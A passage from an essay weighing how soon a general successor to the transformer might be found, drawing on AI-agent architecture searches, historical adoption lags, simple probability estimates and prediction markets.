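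The agent arrived at different designs for the three kinds of data, mainly because of the order in which it tried things. When Wijaya moved the 41 changes from one kind of data to another, none raised the loss by more than 1 per cent. This is modest evidence for a shared design, at least for sequences of symbols and very small networks. Several of the most useful changes, including gated feed-forward layers, were already standard in language models.

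In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had AI agents design language models beyond the standard transformer. According to Scripps AI Enablement's summary, *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, two of the designs were 2.4 and 3.8 per cent more accurate than Meta's Llama 3.2 design when all had about a billion weights and equal training data. The agents' best designs also beat those from *Composer*, an earlier Meta program that searches for good mixtures of attention and other layers. But in a separate test on long documents, the agents' designs scored 2.3 to 2.6 per cent below the best human ones. Meta has not released the code, so the results are hard for outsiders to check.

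The strongest result so far came in October. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. Each kept private notes, and all could read one another's results. Since every experiment cost money, a formula decided which agent got the next one:

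A_i = r_i + c √(ln N / N_i)

Here r_i is the average improvement agent i has brought, N_i is the number of turns it has had, N is the total for all agents, and c sets how much the team favours exploring. (The actual version gives recent turns more weight.) Suppose c is 0.1 and the agents have had 30 turns in total. An agent with ten turns and an average improvement of 0.10 gets a score of about 0.16. An agent with one turn and no improvement gets 0.18, so it goes next.

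After 80 turns and 63 trained networks, the best design was Context-First DeltaNet, a modified version of Gated DeltaNet-2, which is a successor to Gated DeltaNet. Its memory holds the usual table of numbers and a single list that contributes the same information to every query. When the memory makes a wrong prediction, the network corrects the list first and uses the table for any remaining error. Four agents contributed to the idea, one of them by working out why another agent's version had made some scores worse.

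The comparison was fairer than ASI-ARCH's, because every design got the same amount of compute.

| Accuracy | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights: common sense | 43.6 | 43.3 |
| 150 million weights: finding planted facts | 25.8 | 29.8 |
| 1.3 billion weights: common sense | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| 1.3 billion weights: finding planted facts | 66.9 | 67.3 |

The new design's main gain in the small network was in finding planted facts, but that advantage almost disappeared in the larger one. Its advantage in common sense appeared only at the larger size, where Gated DeltaNet-2 did worse than the older Gated DeltaNet. The new design still led in every category, but these shifts suggest that luck affected the size of the gains.

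Liu and colleagues also tested how much the team's organisation contributed. The full team's best design scored 1.04 on their combined measure of improvement. The best score was 0.54 without the scientific backgrounds and 0.56 without private notes. They report only one search for each arrangement, so part of this difference could be luck too.

In all these searches, the people who built the system also did the testing. The largest networks had about 1.3 billion weights, and training Llama 3.1 took roughly 50,000 times as much compute as the final Context-First DeltaNet run. Three of the searches run by language models went beyond text, but with very small networks: Wijaya's, the one for physics equations, and the photograph-sorting loop of Khalid and colleagues. The agents in Liu's team were asked to find a better memory layer and did, but they could not change the depth, the width or the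 feed-forward layers.

### Whether AI will find its own successor

One reason to expect more from automated search is that the agents are improving quickly. Many groups can afford a $60,000 search, and a better language model can propose better designs without any change to the rest of the system. Testing the right idea could also take little compute, as it did with the original transformer. The publication Transformer describes the possibility that scaled-up language models will fall short of general intelligence but still be able to design the systems that reach it.

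Laboratories say their models do a growing share of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Both measures are about how much work the models do, and a system could do most of a laboratory's coding without ever proposing a new kind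 of network.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has bet that "there is another new architecture to find", with a gain as big as the transformer's over the LSTM, and has suggested that AI could help find it. Marcus quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and takes this as an admission that scaling will not be enough. Altman seems to have made the remark in a February talk to student programmers. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told them current sophomores would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", so he was probably predicting a further gain rather than conceding that current methods had failed. He offered no evidence that such an architecture exists.

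In The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman defends scaling but says that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that require good judgement. Searching for a new architecture is such a task, because researchers may have to pursue an idea for months before it beats the established design.

Experiments also limit how much faster thinking can help. If AI speeds up a share p of a project by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

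1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of a project's time goes to thinking and coding and the other half to waiting for networks to train, AI that does the thinking and coding 100 times faster would cut the total time by about half.

This limit restricts a large laboratory less than it seems to, because the laboratory can run thousands of thorough tests at moderate size, though only a handful at full size. The greater risk is that quick early tests will reject good designs. A program that judges designs after five minutes, or at 20 million weights, will discard any whose advantage appears only with more time or more weights, and agents that propose more designs will discard more of these.

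The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone accepts the argument in principle. He told Transformer that a language model that can do research might invent a way for networks to keep learning after their release. But he doesn't expect this to happen soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for such models to "go outside [the current] paradigm". Others in the field expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

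The searches so far fit Marblestone's view, since they produced variations on known designs and the most successful ones contained the fewest original ideas. But they are weak evidence about what the models could do, because people gave the models an existing design to improve and rewarded quick gains on standard tests. Human researchers under the same conditions also mostly produce variations. A better test would be to train a language model only on text written before 2017, give it the recurrent networks of the time and a modest budget, and see whether it proposes removing the recurrence.

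## How long the discovery might take

How long the discovery might take depends on the kind of generality. A single design that can be trained for many kinds of task looks closest. DreamerV3 comes near this for control tasks, although nobody has shown that it also works for translation or protein structures. A single set of weights that can perform many kinds of task is further off, especially for robots. The ability to learn new tasks has improved fastest for on-screen tasks, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, and much more slowly for tasks that involve handling objects.

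The length of the wait also depends on which event counts as the discovery. It could be invention, when someone builds and describes a design; proof at scale, when the design beats established ones on tasks and at sizes that matter in practice; or wide use, when most leading groups in a field have adopted it. These events can be decades apart. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, was working on translation software when the transformer appeared. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he recalls that it was obviously useful for translation right away, but that he couldn't have foreseen how important it would become in the rest of machine learning. A general architecture could likewise exist for years before anyone recognises how general it is.

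### From invention to wide use

| Design | Invention | Proof at scale | Wide use | Years from invention to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1980, with gradient descent from 1989 | 2012 | about 2014 | 34, or 25 from 1989 |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 18–19 |
| Attention alongside recurrence | 2014 | 2016 | 2016 | 2 |
| Transformer in language | 2017 | 2018 | 2018 | 1 |
| Transformer in vision | 2017 | 2020 | 2021–22 | 4–5 |
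| State-space layers | 2021 | 2024 | 2025–26, in hybrids | 4–5 |

The dates of wide use are rough, since designs spread gradually.

Convolution and the LSTM took years to become widely useful, mostly because data and hardware were lacking. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with convolution-like layers in 1980, and Yann LeCun's group trained one by gradient descent in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. Banks later used such networks to read cheques. Photographs were too hard until researchers had ImageNet and graphics chips that could process it in under a week. The LSTM needed similar chips and large collections of recorded speech and translated text. It also needed a way to clear its memory, which the 1997 version lacked and researchers added around 2000.

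By 2017, the chips, data and software were ready. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), most leading language systems used the transformer by 2018, and its lead over older designs was especially wide when developers first trained it on very large collections of text. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits its later spread partly to free software libraries such as Hugging Face's. Google's code was hard to read because it depended on the company's internal systems, so early on Rush published a version with a running explanation.

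The delay in vision is harder to explain by a lack of resources. Google already had about 300 million labelled pictures in 2017, when it published the transformer, and the Vision Transformer changed the design very little. Part of the reason for the delay seems to be that convolution worked well and few people expected a plain transformer to beat it.

State-space layers are another kind of fixed-size memory. In S4, the version that Albert Gu and colleagues published in 2021, the layer updates its memory, h, and produces an output, y, by

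h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the current token's vector, and A, B and C are learned matrices. The update contains no nonlinear function, so a chip can process a whole sequence at once, which it can't do with an LSTM. But S4 treated every token the same way, which made it weak at language. In 2023, Mamba let B and C depend on the token, so the network could store one word and ignore another. A year later, AI21 combined Mamba layers with attention in Jamba, which has 52 billion weights.

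Today's hybrids use state-space layers or relatives such as Gated DeltaNet. The research institute Ai2 wrote in *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. Hybrids took time to arrive partly because S4 had to be repaired first. The size of the benefit probably mattered too, since making long inputs cheaper to process gives a company less reason to switch than better answers would.

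The newer lags are much shorter, which suggests that a design that runs well on current chips could go from invention to wide use in one to five years. A design that needs a new kind of chip, or data that nobody has collected, could take as long as convolution did. The table includes only designs that succeeded, so it would omit an excellent design published in 2015 that everyone ignored.

### Estimating the wait from past discoveries

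The simplest estimate assumes that field-changing designs turn up at random but at a steady average rate. If researchers found k of them in the past T years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

P = 1 − e^(−kt/T)

where kt/T is the expected number of discoveries in t years and e^(−kt/T) is the chance that there are none. Convolution trained by gradient descent, the LSTM and the transformer make three in the 37 years from 1989 to 2026. For the next ten years, P is 1 − e^(−30/37), or 56 per cent. Someone who starts in 2012, when deep learning began to spread, finds one such design in 14 years and gets 51 per cent.

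The two figures agree mostly by luck. Other reasonable ways of counting give different answers.

| Discoveries counted | Years | Chance of another within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, LSTM, transformer | 37 | 56% |
| The same, without convolution, because its discovery starts the clock | 37 | 42% |
| Convolution, LSTM, attention, transformer | 37 | 66% |
| Transformer | 14 | 51% |

Three events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.8 discoveries in 37 years, which puts the chance of another within ten years between 20 and 88 per cent. An estimate based on one discovery in 14 years gives a range of 4 to 97 per cent. Nine years without a successor to the transformer are weak evidence that discoveries have become rarer, because a gap that long has a probability of about 48 per cent at a rate of three in 37 years.

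People may disagree about what counts as the discovery. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Kyunghyun Cho, who helped to introduce attention in 2014, calls the transformer the culmination of three decades of good practice, including shortcut connections between layers, normalisation and attention itself. On that view, dating the discovery to 2017 is partly arbitrary. In the same collection, Zachary Lipton doubts that architecture deserves so much credit, and thinks an equally massive effort with something like a traditional recurrent network might have achieved similar feats. Gundlach and colleagues compared scaling curves and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. This counts against Lipton's view, but their networks were tiny.

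A count made today also misses designs whose importance nobody has recognised yet. A forecaster in 2010 could reasonably have counted no field-changing designs, because convolution and the LSTM still had only limited uses. The formula would then have given a probability of zero for the decade when deep learning became dominant.

All these figures are for when a design is invented. If wide use takes another two years, a design must appear within eight years to be in wide use by 2036, and the 56 per cent chance falls to 48 per cent. If the lag is as long as the LSTM's, only a design that already exists could be in wide use by then.

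### When nobody has found the thing before

The constant-rate estimate is about another step like the transformer. It can't be used for an architecture that passes every strict test of generality, because researchers have never found one, and k would be zero. Laplace's rule of succession can deal with this case. It treats each year as one attempt and starts from the view that every yearly chance of success, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely. After T years of failure, the chance of success within the next t years is

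P = t / (T + t + 1)

If the search began in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field, T is 70 and the chance of discovery in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12 per cent. If it began in 2012, T is 14 and the chance is 40 per cent. If it began in 2017, when Kaiser and Gomez asked for a unified model across domains, T is 9 and the chance is 50 per cent.

Counting from the founding of AI makes sense because its founders wanted general methods. But no computer before the 2000s could have trained a network large enough to test whether such a method worked, so many of those 70 years hardly count as time spent searching. Starting in 2012 or 2017 avoids this problem but relies on hindsight to choose the date.

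The rule also assumes that such an architecture exists. If the starting chance of that is instead 50 per cent, 14 years of failure count heavily against it, because under the rule's other assumptions an architecture that exists would have only a 1 in 15 chance of going unfound for that long. The chance that it exists falls to about 6 per cent, and the chance of finding it within ten years falls from 40 to 2.5 per cent. These figures are far too pessimistic if one thinks that the yearly chance of finding it was always going to be small, but they show how much of the 40 per cent comes from assuming that the architecture exists rather than from evidence.

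Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, thinks there is evidence that something better than the transformer exists, because some of the transformer's worst properties are mathematical and not just engineering problems. He cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that attention's computation must grow with the square of the input's length, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This makes it pointless to wait for a much faster way to calculate full attention. But the proof doesn't show that another operation can do everything attention does with less computation, and the limit on copying with a fixed-size memory suggests that such an operation might lose some of attention's abilities.

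### What could change the rate

Both estimates assume that a year of research in 2030 is no more likely to produce a discovery than a year in 1990, although far more people now work on neural networks. If the rate stays at three discoveries in 37 years, the chance of another field-changing design within ten years is 56 per cent. That chance rises to 74 per cent if the rate grows by 10 per cent a year, and falls to 39 per cent if it shrinks by 10 per cent a year.

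The rule of succession is even more sensitive to how attempts are counted. If each attempt is a fixed amount of effort rather than a year, the probability of success in the next decade is roughly that decade's share of all effort from 1956 to the decade's end. That share is 39 per cent if effort grows by 5 per cent a year, and 84 per cent if it grows by 20 per cent. Compute alone can't be the right measure of effort, because training the same design on more chips is not another attempt to find a new one. If training compute were the measure, and its growth of about fourfold a year continued, the rule would make success within ten years almost certain.

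There is a good reason to expect each unit of effort to achieve less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues described growth with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace held only because the number of researchers rose as fast as their productivity fell. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years.

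Architecture research could follow this pattern if people found the easy designs first. Thousands of papers since 2017 have not produced a comparable successor to the transformer, which fits that explanation. But Bloom and colleagues measured steady improvement in quantities such as chip density and crop yields, and it isn't clear that their result applies to rare jumps. A jump can also make new ideas easy to find, as the transformer did for researchers who then applied it to new kinds of data.

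Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence that jumps matter more than steady improvement. They accounted for a 3,360-fold rise in the efficiency of training language models by 2023, relative to an LSTM. The move to the transformer contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between network size and amount of data, which is not a change of architecture, contributed 3.7, and everything else they included contributed about 2.6. Because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, efficiency can appear to rise every year because laboratories train larger networks, even if nobody discovers anything. A smooth trend in efficiency is therefore poor evidence that researchers find new designs at a steady rate.

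Incentives also affect the rate. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Demis Hassabis said that the returns from scaling were still substantial, though a bit smaller than at the start, and that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would gain a bigger advantage over the next few years. He has an interest in saying so, since he credits Google's laboratories with about 90 per cent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI. Still, if enlarging networks brings less benefit than before, companies have more reason to fund risky designs. Automated research could raise the rate much further, although the designs it has produced so far are variations on familiar ones, and testing at full scale would still be slow.

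### Stated odds and a wager

Hassabis has also given odds on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs big ideas that are still missing. Y Combinator asked him how much of the final architecture for AGI already exists in *Demis Hassabis*, an interview that StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026) dates to 29 April. He named continual learning, long-term reasoning, consistency and some aspects of memory as unsolved. Existing techniques might scale up to solve them with small improvements, he said, or there might be "one or two big ideas left". He put the odds between these two possibilities at about 50-50 and doubted that more than two big ideas were missing.

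Those odds cover missing ideas of any kind, not only new network designs. The interviewer's examples of existing components were pretraining, training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning, which are ways to train and run a network. Hassabis was fairly sure that all of them would be part of the final system. A missing idea about memory could be a new kind of layer or a new training method for transformers. In January, Hassabis had told Kantrowitz (2026) that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". He gave no date for the missing ideas, so the odds can't be used to estimate a waiting time.

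A wager between Rush and Jonathan Frankle is much closer to the question. Frankle was then at Harvard and later became chief AI scientist at Databricks. Rush's page for the wager, *transformers-bet*, dates from March 2022, and Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the terms. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing"; otherwise Rush wins.

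Rush took his side because of S4, which had done well on several tasks and worked very differently from a transformer. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded, with some disappointment, that nothing important had changed in the core design. He hoped somebody in a small laboratory would invent something radically new. But in October 2022 he told the CS224U podcast, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He explained that very large models require years of planning, so the people who train them avoid big changes, and chip makers then build hardware for the dominant design.

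Frankle bases his confidence on history. According to TubeGraph's summary of Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 47* (2024), he thinks that good architectures are extremely hard to find and that it took about a generation to get from the LSTM to the transformer. In his view, newcomers tend to expect the next big design soon, whereas science makes a large leap and then consolidates. The table of lags supports his account of the LSTM, which was 20 years old when the transformer appeared, but a single gap is weak evidence of how long the next one will be.

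Frankle looks likely to win, since no model known to work without attention leads the general rankings of language models. But the terms leave room for argument, and the leading companies don't publish their designs. A trader on Manifold reported that Rush would accept a mixture of experts as a transformer if the experts are transformers, but another trader's question about hybrids such as Jamba got no clear answer there. Rush wasn't sure how to count diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise in steps, when they rely mainly on attention.

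This may be why the forecasts differ so much. On Manifold, where people bet play money, Frankle's side had a 64 per cent chance in April 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a nearly identical question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), stood at 98 per cent in November 2025, with only 19 forecasters. A stricter Manifold question, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, required any successor to differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and stood at 97 per cent for the transformer in December 2025.

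Manifold's market *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* by the end of 2026 comes closer to forecasting a discovery. The new design must differ meaningfully from a standard transformer language model, be much better in some important respect, and be about as good at most tasks. A substantial fusion of a transformer with other components would count, but a change like a mixture of experts would not. In May 2026 the market's probability was 28 per cent. One automated trader had put it at 75 per cent on the grounds that Mamba-3, a state-space design released in March, already met the conditions. Another participant told the trader to recheck the conditions.

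Two questions on Manifold cover a further year, to the end of 2027. *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* counts hybrids as transformers and stood at 16 per cent in February 2026. The constant-rate formula gives a similar figure, 14 per cent, for the same 23 months, but the market requires a new design to spread as well as appear, and only five people had traded. The second question is whether the most capable public multimodal model at the end of 2027 will use a transformer-like architecture. In October 2025 "yes" stood at 63 per cent, which leaves 37 per cent for something else. A single unusual model could be enough for a "no", without the change across most of deep learning that the first question requires.

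### Why dates for human-level AI do not settle it

Forecasts of AGI are far more common than forecasts of a new architecture, and people sometimes use one in place of the other. Hassabis, for example, forecasts when AGI will arrive, which he defines as a system with all of the human brain's cognitive abilities, and none of his dates depends on a particular network design. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he expected it around 2030, or sooner, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In October, he put it two to three years away in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

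The expected waits for AGI and for a new architecture can move in opposite directions. Someone who becomes more confident that transformers will scale to AGI should expect AGI sooner and has less reason to expect a new architecture before it. Someone who thinks that scaling has failed might expect AGI later but a new architecture sooner, because laboratories would put more money into looking for one. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that current approaches would be enough, but they were not asked what is missing or when it might be found. If AGI were built on a transformer, it might find a better architecture within months or show that nobody needs one.

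Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* is about the architecture of the first AGI, separately from its date. In February 2026, traders put the chance of "yes" at 44 per cent. Suppose that figure holds whatever the date of AGI, and that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030. Then the chance of AGI by 2030 is 22 per cent on a transformer and 28 per cent on something else. The other 50 per cent, in which AGI has not arrived by then, includes futures with a much better architecture and futures without one, and a forecast of AGI's date doesn't distinguish between them.

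Even the 28 per cent outcome could occur without a great discovery. Under the market's rules, a model is a transformer if attention layers, including simplified "linear" ones, do most of the mixing of information between tokens. Gated DeltaNet usually counts as linear attention, so a hybrid built mostly from it would probably be a transformer, while one built mostly from Mamba layers would not. Yet the two designs do much the same job, and laboratories already know how to build both.
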